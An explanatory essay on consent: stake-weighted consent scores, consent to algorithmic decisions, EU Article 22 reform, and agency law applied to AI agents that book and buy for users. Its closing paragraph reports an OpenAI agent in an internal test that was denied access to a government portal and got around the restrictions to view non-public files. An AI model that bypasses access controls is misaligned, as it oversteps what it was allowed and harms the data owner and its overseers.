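A party can consent to a decision it had hardly any influence over, as the furniture shop did with the timetable. Farzulla measures influence separately with *L*, a score for effective voice. Each party's influence ranges from 0 (it can't change the outcome) to 1 (it has full influence), and *L* is the average of these values, weighted by stake. In the table, *L* is 33 ÷ 100, or 0.33.

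A higher *L* isn't necessarily fairer. The influences in the table happen to add up to 1. Dividing that total in proportion to the stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey might want, would give the residents 0.2 but lower *L* to 0.285. With the same total, the highest possible *L*, 0.40, would come from letting the bakery decide alone. Influences don't have to add up to 1, and if everyone had a veto they could really use, each party's influence might be close to 1. Still, an auditor should publish each party's influence alongside *L*, because an average doesn't show whether one party has no influence.

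### Holdouts, exaggeration and silence

When *θ* is 1, everyone with a stake has a veto. A single resident could stop the bakery's deliveries, or demand money to allow them. Guerrero argues more generally in *Power Inversion Democracy* that a group that needs everyone's agreement may be unable to act. Vetoes also favour existing arrangements. If the lorry has been coming at five for a year, requiring unanimous consent to change the timetable protects the bakery.

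Farzulla accepts that requiring unanimity can make some collective decisions impossible, but says that a lower threshold is still not equivalent to unanimity. In an emergency, a body might act on a lower threshold if it records why, sets an end date and states any later approval or remedy. Arrhenius's distinction between ideals and methods also applies here. Unanimity is a poor method for running a loading bay, but the test identifies the people whom a decision binds without their agreement, even if it can't show that binding them was wrong. A refusal can also start a negotiation, in which the residents might accept a lorry at half past six.

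Stakes may also be impossible to compare. The bakery's stake is a cheaper delivery and the residents' is sleep, and no way of weighing one against the other is obviously correct. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would weigh them using a theory of justice that ranks people's interests. That is consistent, but people disagree about justice, which is one reason they hold votes. Farzulla suggests that using separate classes of affected parties may sometimes be more honest than using a single scale. The building's rules could require agreement from both two-thirds of the shops and two-thirds of the flats, so nobody would have to weigh sleep against cheaper delivery. Someone would still have to choose the classes and set a threshold for each.

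Even with an agreed scale, people have a reason to exaggerate their stakes if a bigger stake means more votes. The bakery will say it needs a small saving to survive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that voters gain nothing by voting against their real preference once the weights are fixed, but they can still lie while the weights are being set. Outside evidence can limit exaggeration. The haulier's price list shows how much the early slot saves, and a sound meter by a bedroom window shows how loud the alarm is. Goodin and Tanasoca's fixed allowance also discourages exaggeration, because votes used on the loading bay can't be used on anything else.

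Some options should be ruled out no matter how many people consent. Suppose the lorry would block the flats' fire exit for an hour each morning. With the first set of stakes, a two-thirds rule would authorize this because the shops have 80% of the total. Before the vote, Farzulla would remove any option that violates a protected right, but he admits that his rule doesn't show which rights deserve protection.

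Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope to derive basic rights from proportionality itself. They reason that only I have a stake in my thoughts or my physical integrity, so only I should have power over them. This argument works for thoughts but is harder to apply to bodies. A patient who will die without a kidney has an enormous stake in whether a healthy stranger donates one, perhaps larger than the stranger's own. Most people would still say the patient should get no vote. A separate list of protected rights therefore seems unavoidable, at least for any threshold below unanimity.

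The result can also depend on how silence is counted. Suppose the building has ten flats with a stake of 2 each, and the company puts a card through every door. Tenants in three flats agree to the early lorry, those in one refuse and those in six don't reply. If silence counts as consent, *q* is 0.98. If it counts as refusal, *q* is 0.86, which fails a nine-tenths rule. Farzulla would report both figures and wouldn't describe the silent tenants as consenting, since they may have been away or afraid to annoy the landlord.

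Under a unanimity rule, this lets people block a decision by ignoring their post, because nobody can verify that everyone agreed. A body that can't work this way can choose a lower threshold or count only the votes cast, as most elections do. Low turnout isn't always harmful. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a minority of 40% with high stakes facing a majority of 60% with low stakes. If more than a third of the majority stays at home, the minority wins, which is roughly what votes proportional to stakes would have achieved. But turnout can just as easily fall among people with a lot to lose, for example because they work two jobs.

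Some affected parties, such as a baby in one of the flats, can't answer at all, so unanimous consent is impossible unless someone answers for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the child's share of power to a trustee, ideally the person most likely to take proper account of the child's interests. For a decision that affects the child's sleep, that would usually be a parent. For general political questions, they would leave children's interests to the whole electorate instead of giving parents extra votes.

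### People who never use the system

The residents are also people who never use the system that affects them. They have no account to close and no terms to reject, so they can't leave. Designers who practice value-sensitive design call such people *indirect stakeholders*. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) studies an overlapping group, people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with them, such as Reddit's volunteer moderators, who made more than 8,000 forums private to protest the company's data deals with AI firms. The residents belong only to the first group, because nothing they do affects the scheduling agent.

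Ajmani and colleagues describe participation as a ladder with three rungs, each of which depends on the ones below it. People first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a real chance to agree or refuse, and then the ability to shape the outcome. The residents would therefore need a notice in the stairwell before they were given a vote, because a vote wouldn't help much if they still believed that the haulier alone had chosen five o'clock.

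The researchers interviewed three AI researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They found them through advocacy mailing lists, moderator forums and similar channels. Interviews like these can show what frustrates people who already know they have a connection to AI, but not how many others are affected without knowing it. Those people are the hardest to identify. The researchers also ask whether everyone becomes a stakeholder once a system faces the public. The all-affected principle raises the same difficulty, and proportional stakes again offer a partial answer. A scheduling agent might affect the whole street a little, but its operator can start by asking the people who sleep above the loading bay.

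Developers often train agents such as the ones the shops use with a *reward*, a number that goes up when the software does what they want. Losing reward isn't enough to put an agent on the list of affected parties, because, as Farzulla warns, a reward may be only an engineering signal and not a measure of welfare. If rewards determined stakes, a developer could make the bakery agent's stake ten times larger by multiplying every reward by ten, even though the agent's best course of action would stay the same. Whether any AI system has interests of its own is a separate question, which the size of its reward can't settle. At the loading bay, the stake of 40 belongs to the bakery's owner.

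## Consent to being judged by an algorithm

The calculation of *q* in the loading bay vote counted every yes as valid consent. But someone who agrees while drunk, misinformed or desperate may not have validly consented, and an auditor who counts that answer will overstate how far people authorized the decision. The problem is more common with software, because people often agree by ticking a box about a system they have never seen.

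### When a yes counts

Valid consent has five main conditions, including *capacity*, *information* and *voluntariness*. The person must be able to understand and weigh what she is agreeing to, so a benefits claimant with advanced dementia can't consent to a data check even if she signs the form. She also needs enough information to reach a considered decision. Her consent must be voluntary, which rules out threats. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) say in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that voluntary consent also requires reasonable alternatives, a requirement they take partly from the philosopher A. John Simmons.

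Consent also has a *scope*. A claimant who lets the office check her address hasn't agreed that its contractor may use the address to build a product for landlords. If the arrangement is ongoing, she also needs to be able to *withdraw*. Withdrawal stops future checks but doesn't make the earlier ones wrongful.

In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, a paper on how software agents should handle consent, Singh (2022) adds the conditions that the party asking for consent must not mislead the person or hold her in subjection. Singh also lists attention separately from mental fitness, which is useful for online forms because many people who could understand the small print never read it.

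Philosophers disagree about what kind of act consent is. If it is purely mental, it is hard to see how a claimant's consent gives an office any new permission before she communicates it. If it is purely a communication, a claimant who ticks the wrong box by mistake has consented. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, whom Singh cites, distinguishes wrongdoing from culpability. An office that harms the claimant by relying on her mistaken tick does wrong, because she never really agreed, but it isn't culpable if it believed she had. That defence gets weaker if the office's records show that most people tick the box two seconds after opening a ten-page notice.

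### Agreement without a signature

A claimant who signs a form gives *express* consent. *Tacit* consent is agreement through silence or conduct, as when a gym tells members that a class will move to seven o'clock unless someone objects by Friday, and nobody does.

The philosopher John Locke argued that people who never swore allegiance to a government must still obey it because they tacitly consent by living in its territory. Singh recounts the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent meaningless. Locke makes consent essential to being subject to the law, but if residence counts as consent, people who reject the government are subject to it on the same terms as people who accept it. A benefits form that reads "by applying, you accept automated checks" has the same defect if the office scores all applicants whether or not they agree.

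The requirement of reasonable alternatives rules out many other cases of supposed tacit consent. Silence counts as consent only if people know they have been asked and can refuse without losing too much. The gym's members probably meet these conditions, but the tenants who didn't return the card about the early lorry may not.

*Hypothetical* consent is what someone would agree to if asked under suitable conditions, such as being well informed. Surgeons rely on something like it when they operate on an unconscious patient. The claimant might well have agreed to fraud checks that keep the benefits scheme affordable. But if a man would have sold his bicycle for £100, a buyer who takes it and leaves the money has still taken it without permission. Hypothetical consent can be a good reason to think that an arrangement serves someone's interests, but it doesn't mean she has permitted it.

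The philosopher David Estlund argues that a person can be bound as though she had consented if it would be wrong for her to refuse. He calls this *normative* consent. It fits the benefits office better than tacit consent does, since it is arguably wrong to claim public money and refuse every check. But a duty to accept some check doesn't imply a duty to accept this particular one. If a caseworker could verify the same facts with two telephone calls, it is hard to see what would be wrong with refusing a score that nobody will explain.

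### The case for limiting consent to small matters

Consent is an attractive basis for power because a person who grants it for her own good reasons can see the power as an extension of her freedom. It also suits private companies, which normally acquire power over people through contracts. Stone and Mittelstadt nevertheless conclude that it will rarely justify automated decision systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

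1. Consent gives someone rightful power over a person only if it is informed and voluntary.
2. People often don't know that a system is in use, or how its operator uses it.
3. Even when they know, many of them can't understand how the model works.
4. People often have no reasonable alternative to being subject to such a system.
5. Going without the good or service is a reasonable alternative only when it isn't very important.
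6. So consent can at best justify low-risk or less consequential uses.

The second premise alone settles the claimant's case, because the office never told her about the score. Stone and Mittelstadt call this *operational* opacity and think better disclosure could reduce it. They are less hopeful about the *technical* opacity in the third premise. A model can combine millions of interdependent features, and a simplified explanation leaves most of that out. They add that informed consent arguably requires knowing about the training data, how the operator fitted the model into its other procedures, and how all this affects the person's likely outcome.

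People can lack alternatives to being judged by an algorithm for several reasons. A defendant can't choose another criminal court, so they can't avoid a risk score used there. In other sectors, every provider may use an algorithm. Or an alternative may be impractical, such as a public school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away to attend.

Distance limits some families' choices more than others'. Suppose the local school uses an admissions algorithm, and a school that doesn't is forty minutes away by car and two hours by bus. A family with a car can refuse the algorithm, while a family without one can't. If the admissions system is legitimate only with consent, it may be legitimate for the first family and illegitimate for the second. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that a consent standard would leave socially and economically marginalised people more exposed to illegitimate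 systems. A defender of consent could answer that applying the standard correctly identifies an injustice that already existed. That seems right, but identifying the injustice doesn't give the second family another school they can reach.

Stone and Mittelstadt's argument is narrower than its conclusion suggests, because it concerns new relations of power. These arise when an outside firm gains influence over a decision or when software changes what the existing decider can do. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that people who already hold legitimate power don't need to acquire it again, so an insurer or lender that prices its products within the law may need no further consent. A bank that moves its paper checklist into a computer program may have changed very little. But the benefits office gave a contractor a part in deciding who gets paid, so the claimant can reasonably ask who agreed to that.

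### Agreeing to a rule without understanding the model

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A learner driver consents to an examiner's judgment without knowing how his brain reaches it. She knows what he will assess, what happens if she fails and that she can take the test again. If that is enough for a driving test, a claimant shouldn't have to understand a model's weights to consent to its use.

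A claimant does need to know what she is risking. Suppose the office tells claimants that software will compare their claims with earlier ones, that 40 of every 1,000 honest claimants face a suspension, that suspensions last three weeks on average, and that the office then pays everything it owes. Many people could make a sensible decision with that information.

But the average may be badly wrong for a particular person. If the office suspends 300 of every 1,000 honest claimants who have several jobs and have recently moved, the claimant from the earlier example faces a 30% risk, not the 4% stated in the notice. The office could discover this by comparing outcomes for different groups, without knowing how the model works. The difficulty of understanding the model is therefore less of an obstacle than the third premise suggests, provided that someone measures the consequences and tells the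 people affected. Stone and Mittelstadt partly allow for this, since they include likely outcomes among the things people need to know, but they also doubt that everyone can or will understand enough about how the systems operate.

Explanations of individual decisions are of limited help with consent. If the office tells the claimant afterwards that her two moves raised her score, she may be better able to challenge the suspension, but the explanation comes too late to inform her agreement. An earlier explanation could inform it, but she would still have no other benefits office to turn to.

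### Asking again, asking together and asking for a human

Under *dynamic consent*, an organisation keeps asking for consent as circumstances change, and people can revise their earlier choices. This addresses scope and withdrawal. If the contractor retrains the model in March, consent given in January may not cover the new version. Singh similarly notes that because no business contract can anticipate everything, some legal scholars emphasise the continuing relationship between the parties, which leaves room to renegotiate.

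The drawback is the number of requests. Someone who uses twenty services that each update a model every month would get 240 requests a year, and would probably soon stop reading them. The office could ask again only after changes that matter, such as a new power to stop payments, but then it would be deciding for her which changes matter.

Under *collective consent*, a group negotiates for individuals. A claimants' association could hire a statistician, demand error rates for people with several jobs and bargain over the threshold of 70. This could give claimants much of the information they lack and somewhat reduce the imbalance of power. But a majority's agreement isn't personal consent from a member who voted against it, let alone from a claimant who never joined. The association would need another basis for binding them, such as a fair vote, which is closer to democratic authorization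 than to consent.

A real opportunity to choose a human decision-maker would let the claimant refuse the score without giving up the benefit, which would remove the difficulty in the fifth premise. But the human route has to be a reasonable alternative in practice. If scored claims take two days and human ones take six weeks, a claimant whose rent is due on Friday has no real choice. The caseworker also mustn't see the score, because it could still influence the decision after the claimant has refused it.

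The conclusion that consent suits only low-stakes uses looks too broad when people have an opt-out of this kind. A cancer scan matters enormously to a patient, but if an equally good radiologist is available at the same hospital on the same day, the patient loses very little by refusing the software, and that makes consent voluntary. Such opt-outs may be uncommon, though, because organisations often buy software to avoid paying for a human alternative.

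The opt-out also doesn't explain what entitles the office to decide a claim. A claimant who freely chooses the score has agreed to a method of checking her claim, but she still can't take the claim elsewhere. The office's entitlement to decide it has to come from benefits law and whatever makes that law legitimate.

### A film, a loan and a cell

The consequences of refusing to be judged by an algorithm differ greatly between a film recommender, a loan application and a pretrial risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to offend or miss a court date if released before trial.

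| System | What refusing costs | What consent can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Searching the catalogue by hand, or cancelling a subscription | Its use on the subscriber, if a clear notice explains it |
| Loan score | Depends on the need for money and on whether other lenders use the same score | Its use where a comparable loan is available without it |
| Pretrial risk score | Possibly liberty, and the defendant can't choose another court | Very little, even if the defendant signs a form |

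Even with a film recommender, a user can consent only for herself. Singh gives the example of an app that posts a picture of a user with her friends, which needs the friends' consent as well as hers. Similarly, a subscriber can accept how a recommender ranks films for her, but she can't accept that ranking on behalf of a director whose film it ranks low.

The loan is harder to classify because the harm of refusing depends on the borrower. Someone who wants a better holiday can wait a year, but someone whose boiler breaks in January can't. Applying to other banks gives her no real alternative if they all buy their scores from the same agency. The bank may already have the right to turn her down, as Stone and Mittelstadt allow, but that doesn't by itself show what entitles the agency to influence the decision.

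Their example of a pretrial score is COMPAS, a risk assessment tool from the American company Northpointe. They argue that its use gave Northpointe influence over detention that had belonged to the state, and changed how judges decide. If a court asked defendants to consent to the tool, and refusing meant staying in a cell, their signatures would show only that they wanted to get out.

Letting defendants choose a judge who doesn't see the score would be better, but the judge might still draw conclusions from the choice. Defendants who expect a low score will tend to accept the assessment, and those who expect a high one will tend to refuse. A judge who notices this pattern may treat refusal as a sign of danger, which would again put defendants who refuse at a disadvantage. To prevent this, the court would have to hide the choice from the judge, for example by also withholding scores in some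 randomly chosen cases.

### Article 22 and its unfinished reform

European law lets people consent to automated decisions even on serious matters such as loans. Article 22, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case, bans solely automated decisions, but explicit consent is one of the exceptions. A person whose case falls under the consent or contract exception still has at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. This wording of the safeguards comes from the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft amendment dated 21 May.

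These rights make the borrower's original consent less risky, because she can agree to the software without giving up all access to a human, but they don't make it better informed. A right to reach a human after the decision is still weaker than being able to choose one beforehand, because she may have to live with a refusal while she waits.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Like AK Europa, EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, worried that this would weaken the general ban. The first compromise draft in the Council appeared to drop the change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

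A revised version returned in April. In an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council presidency said its text preserved the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The presidency also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could also make it. The May draft takes the same approach and adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

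A lender that can rely on the contract exception doesn't need to ask for consent. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at EDRi, had criticised the Commission's version of the necessity test in March. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) warned that if necessity depends on how a company designs its service, a company can justify automated decisions by building its business around them. For example, a lender could employ no loan officers and then argue that it can't operate without the software.

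The looser test has some merit, because a human could make almost any lending decision given enough time, so under a strict reading the contract exception would almost never apply. But the looser test also removes a reason to offer borrowers a human alternative at the start, and that alternative could have made their consent voluntary.

None of these amendments to Article 22 is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported four days later that the European Parliament had not adopted its own position and that negotiations couldn't begin until it had. The package's AI rules, however, were adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

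### What a click shows

Online consent owes much to a doctrine called *notice and choice*, which Singh traces to the privacy scholar Alan Westin's work in 1967. Under this doctrine, a company respects people's privacy if it tells them what it will do with their information and asks them to agree. It spread because it is easy to implement, as a software company only needs to display its licence and a button to accept it.

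Singh argues that users are poorly placed to predict how companies will share, analyse and combine their data. A runner may be happy for an app to record her route and for a supermarket to record her shopping, without imagining what an insurer could infer from both. Singh also cites Fassl, Gröber and Krombholz (2021) to support the view that people accept whatever terms they are offered because the terms are complex and non-negotiable. If that is right, clicking "agree" is weak evidence that users understood the terms or accepted them freely. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove likewise regards consent in privacy law as mostly a fiction.

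A company could get better evidence of informed consent by questioning a sample of users just after they click to agree. It could ask who will receive their location data, for example, and whether they could have used the service without agreeing. If most of them answered incorrectly, the company's log of clicks would be poor evidence of informed consent. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's approach, as Singh describes it, depends less on what each user understands. She would develop privacy norms for the context in which people share information, so that what they tell a doctor, for instance, doesn't reach an employer just because they missed a line in a notice.

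The Commission wanted to reduce "cookie consent fatigue" by letting people give or refuse consent through automatic signals, which browsers would have to support, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) confirms that the Council removed that proposal from its position. Rijo reports that the Council instead wants to list six purposes for which cookies need no consent and to make websites wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again.

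The waiting period prevents a website from asking on every visit until the user agrees. Without it, someone who visits daily and always refuses could face 365 requests in a year. With a four-month wait, she would face three. She would still have to refuse separately on every other website she uses, whereas a browser signal could have sent her refusal to all of them.

The Council's position may also make consent less important for AI. According to the privacy group noyb, cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, a new Article 88bis presumes that companies have an overriding "legitimate interest" in processing personal data to train or use AI. They would then not need consent, even from people who have never been their customers. Noyb campaigns against the change, and the Council's May draft was more guarded, allowing for cases where a person's rights outweigh the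 company's interest. The October text refers to the existing right to object in specific cases, but someone whose old social media posts end up in a training set would have to discover that a company was using them before they could object.

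## Consent given through an AI agent

Someone tired of refusing cookies on every website could let an AI agent do it for her. The same agent could book hotels and accept suppliers' terms, and she might never see what it agreed to. Whether its agreement counts as her consent depends on what she permitted, what she led others to believe she had permitted, and what she does if she finds out.

Courts in common law countries, such as England and the United States, already have rules for consent given through a human agent. Agency law treats the relationship between principal and agent as consensual. The principal agrees that the agent will act for her and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

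### How a human agent binds a principal

*Actual authority* is the permission that the principal has given, as the agent reasonably understands it. It can cover steps that she never mentioned. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document one afternoon and says that it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think he probably had authority because the job was urgent and the boss gave no further directions, though chartering a helicopter would have been harder to justify.

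*Apparent authority* protects the person on the other side of the deal. Suppose a restaurant owner tells a fish supplier that her chef does the ordering, and privately tells the chef never to spend more than €500. If the chef orders €700 of turbot, she has to pay, because the supplier relied on what she said and couldn't have known about the limit. As Desai and Riedl explain, if principals could keep their agents' good deals and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely do business with an agent. But the supplier's belief has to come from something the owner said or did, so a stranger can't acquire authority just by claiming to have it.

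*Ratification* is approval after the fact. If a waiter with no authority at all orders the turbot, and the owner accepts it knowing the price, the order binds her as though she had authorized it from the start. She can't keep the fish and reject the price, because she has to accept the whole deal.

Agents also owe their principals loyalty. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), this duty forbids an agent from profiting personally from the principal's deals, helping the other side, competing with the principal, or using her property or secrets for anyone else's purposes. The principal therefore doesn't have to list every possible betrayal in her instructions.

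An agent normally can't delegate the job to someone else, but Kolt gives two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if the principal's words or actions make it reasonable to believe she consents, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach her and has to protect her interests. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

### Software has nothing to lose

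These rules assume that an agent can agree to serve and can be penalised for serving badly. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to honour the deal with her own money, lose her pay or face a lawsuit. An AI agent can't consent to the relationship and has no money of its own. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects to giving it any because a program that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with whoever it served, which is the problem agency law tries to solve.

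Reasonable belief is also hard to apply to software. A court can ask a human assistant what he thought his boss wanted, but Kolt points out that researchers don't yet know how to establish what an AI agent "knows", or whether it reports this accurately. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions, but this would no longer test the agent's own state of mind.

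Even an AI agent with no interests of its own can fail its user, because a company with commercial interests built it. Kolt describes a customer whose agent negotiates a price with a seller's agent run by the same company. A human broker who secretly worked for both sides would be disloyal. Human agents can often resolve such a conflict by getting informed consent from everyone they represent, but Kolt thinks this is impractical for a popular system with thousands or millions of users.

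None of this lets a business disown its software. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline later suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it had told him, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, as Desai and Riedl recount. The case is less help to a consumer whose shopping agent has accepted a bad deal. She isn't a company making promises to the public, and she may have had much less control over how the software worked.

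Kolt and his critics, Desai and Riedl, agree that agency law doesn't transfer directly to software. They disagree about what should control AI agents' behavior in the way that penalties control people's. Kolt argues that incentives address an agent's motives, but AI agents often fail because they can't do an unfamiliar task. He adds that people can't easily monitor an agent that works much faster than they do, and that other AI agents used as monitors may have the same faults. He therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible, assign liability for harm and take account of people other than the user.

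Desai and Riedl find these proposals too vague for engineers to build from. They use agency law to identify harms to avoid, and look to ordinary software for ways to avoid them. For example, an AI agent can buy blueberries only if the shop's software accepts the order, usually through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program accepts from another. The shop can refuse any order that doesn't identify the buyer and the agent's spending limit, whereas the law can only penalise a human agent who conceals them. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents to avoid conflicts of interest, which they say computer science has so far neglected.

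Desai and Riedl's argument works well for shops that want to be sure of payment, but less well when the other side gains from checking loosely. For example, a haulier with an empty lorry at midnight has little reason to ask whether the agent's user wanted a night delivery. Desai and Riedl also complain that Kolt overlooks third parties, by which they mean people who make contracts with the agent. Kolt does discuss harm to people outside the deal, and an interface between buyer and seller does not protect them.

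Lee notes in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that many lawyers find agency law an intuitive framework for AI agents, while many others are sceptical. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues for keeping agency law and adapting it step by step, because nobody can foresee every complication. That is probably true, but this approach leaves the people in the early cases with the burden of finding out what the rules are.

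### Checking for consent before acting

Singh wanted software to work out beforehand whether it has the consent it needs, whereas courts usually look at consent after something has gone wrong. He models the setting as a *sociotechnical system*, a small society made up of people and organisations, the software agents that help them, and norms about who may do what. An agent in this system has to consider the other members as well as its own user, and ideally would get consent from anyone its action might harm. Singh's paper sets out criteria and research problems, but no procedure that a program could run.

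Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, provide one. They treat consent as an action that lets someone infringe a norm protecting another's resources, for a stated purpose and under stated conditions, without the usual consequences. They write each consent as a list of five items:

⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩

*G* gives consent, *R* receives it, *t* is the action, *g* is the goal that *R* states, and *N* is the set of norms they agree on. When *R* has asked for consent, *N* contains at least an authorization and a commitment. The authorization lets *R* do *t* while a condition *c* holds:

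*c* = *c*<sub>start</sub> and not *c*<sub>expiry</sub>

*R* commits to achieving *g* once it has acted. The two sides can add other norms, such as a ban on using the resource for anything else.

The paper's main example is Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which offered users the names of people in photos. Facebook allegedly stored biometric data from the photos without the consent that Illinois law requires. In the model, a user authorizes Facebook to scan a photo to suggest a tag, from when she uploads the photo until she deletes her account. She hasn't authorized it to store biometric data, so the law's prohibition still applies.

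Before acting, an agent looks up who owns the resource. If someone else owns it and no authorization is on record, the agent tells the owner its goal and asks for consent. The consent then moves through some of seven possible states.

| State | When it applies | In the photo example |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The two sides are discussing terms | Facebook asks to scan the photo for tags and biometric data |
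| Deferred | They can't agree | The user refuses the biometric part and Facebook insists on it |
| Active | They agree | Both accept scanning for tags only |
| Unrealised | The permission expires unused | She deletes her account before the scan |
| Renegotiate | Either side withdraws | She changes her settings before the scan |
| Honoured | *R* keeps to every norm and achieves the goal | Facebook suggests a tag and stores no biometric data |
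| Violated | Someone breaks at least one norm | Facebook scans the photo but never suggests a tag |

The example of a violation is odd. A woman who borrows her neighbour's drill to put up a shelf, drills the holes and never finishes the job has hardly wronged him. Apeiron and colleagues want the commitment to encourage agents to say what they want the resource for, but a ban on other uses would protect the owner more directly.

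The model also assumes that each resource has a single owner who is already identified in the system. This assumption fits a photo of one person better than a group photo. It fits the residents above the loading bay even less well, because someone would first have to register a quiet night as a resource belonging to the residents. Apeiron and colleagues haven't yet built the model into a working multi-agent system or tested it with users.

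### A delivery at half past eleven

The owner of a furniture shop tells his AI agent to book a delivery slot before 22:00 for no more than €30. His agent hands the task to a second agent that specialises in comparing hauliers, but passes on only the price limit. The second agent accepts a slot at 23:30 for €24.

In the notation above, the owner's condition is "before 22:00 and at most €30". The booking meets the price limit but not the time limit, so the condition as a whole is false. The €6 he saves doesn't make up for the late hour.

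| Step | Terms passed on | Does the owner's permission cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to his agent | Before 22:00, at most €30 | Yes |
| His agent to the second agent | At most €30 | Only if he allowed it to pass tasks on |
| Second agent to the haulier | 23:30 for €24 | No |

If the owner never allowed his agent to hand the booking to another agent, the second agent had no authority to book any slot, even one at 21:00. If he did allow it, perhaps by switching on a setting that lets his agent use outside booking services, the second agent had authority to book only up to 22:00. The first agent couldn't pass on more authority than it had, so leaving the time limit out of its message didn't extend the second agent's authority.

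The haulier doesn't know any of this and has a driver waiting. Under the rules for human agents, he could hold the owner to the booking only if the owner had made the second agent look authorized, for example by paying for earlier night deliveries it had arranged. The second agent's own assurance that it was authorized wouldn't be enough.

If the owner reads the confirmation at six that evening and replies that the slot suits him, he ratifies the booking and has to accept the late hour along with the low price.

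If the unwanted booking does bind him, he needs someone to cover his loss. A human agent would be answerable for the subagent's mistake. With software, he would have to complain to the companies that supplied it, and Desai and Riedl expect those companies' terms of service to disclaim any promise that it will work perfectly.

### What a signed delegation proves

The haulier's software could have caught the mistake if it had been able to check the owner's limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons to allow such checks. One credential identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third, linked to both, records what the user permits the agent to do. The haulier's software could then automatically reject a 23:30 booking, provided the second agent had to present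 the owner's original limits and not just a message from the first agent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed *mandates* for purchases. A shopper who is present for the purchase signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and price. A shopper who will be away signs an intent mandate beforehand, which sets conditions such as a maximum price.

| Record | What a valid signature shows | What it can't show |
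|---|---|---|
| Delegation credential | Which user authorized which agent, for what and until when | That the user understood the permission |
| Cart mandate | That the shopper's key approved these items at this price | That she read the list before signing |
| Intent mandate | That her key approved these limits in advance | That she would want this particular purchase |

A credential can also accurately record a permission the owner didn't intend to give. If he says "not too late" and his software translates this as "before midnight", a lorry arriving at 23:30 will pass every check. Showing him the translated limit before he signs would help, but only if he reads it. None of these records shows that anyone besides the signer agreed, so they don't change the residents' position.

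These checks also need a common format, since the owner, the two agents and the haulier may use software from different companies. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorization for AI agents and invited comments on how existing standards could apply. A shared standard would make it easier to trace who had authorized a booking, but someone would still have to decide how much a user must understand before her signature counts as consent.

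### Asking every time or only once

The owner could avoid unwanted bookings by approving each one himself, but then he would be doing much of the work he wanted to delegate. Kolt describes proposals for agents that are uncertain about their users' goals and therefore more likely to ask for clarification. He also notes that every request places some burden on the user.

To estimate roughly when asking is worthwhile, suppose an interruption takes 50 cents' worth of the owner's time and an unwanted booking costs him €30. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that he doesn't want the booking, multiplied by €30, is more than 50 cents, so the chance must be above 1 in 60. If he gets so many requests that he approves them out of habit and catches only half of the unwanted ones, asking saves half as much, and the chance must be above 1 in 30.

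This calculation depends on the agent's estimate of what the owner wants. In the booking chain, the second agent had no reason to think 23:30 was a problem, so it wouldn't have asked. Important limits are safer in a check that runs regardless of what the agent expects, leaving prompts for cases the limits don't settle.

Broad advance consent can permit more than the owner expects. A limit of €30 per booking might seem cautious to him, but an agent that makes 200 bookings could spend €6,000 without exceeding it, so he also needs a limit on the total. He needs an end date too, because on Apeiron and colleagues' account consent doesn't fade with time. In their example, a parent lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep, and the permission still holds while the parent sleeps. Likewise, an instruction the owner gave in January would still hold in June, even if he had forgotten it.

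A reasonable arrangement would be advance consent for routine bookings within fixed limits, with a monthly cap, an expiry date and a prompt for anything unusual. This would protect the owner fairly well but wouldn't give the residents a say.

### Permission that no principal has

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files behind an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent was at first denied some of the information it requested but got around the restrictions. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no private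 data about individuals.

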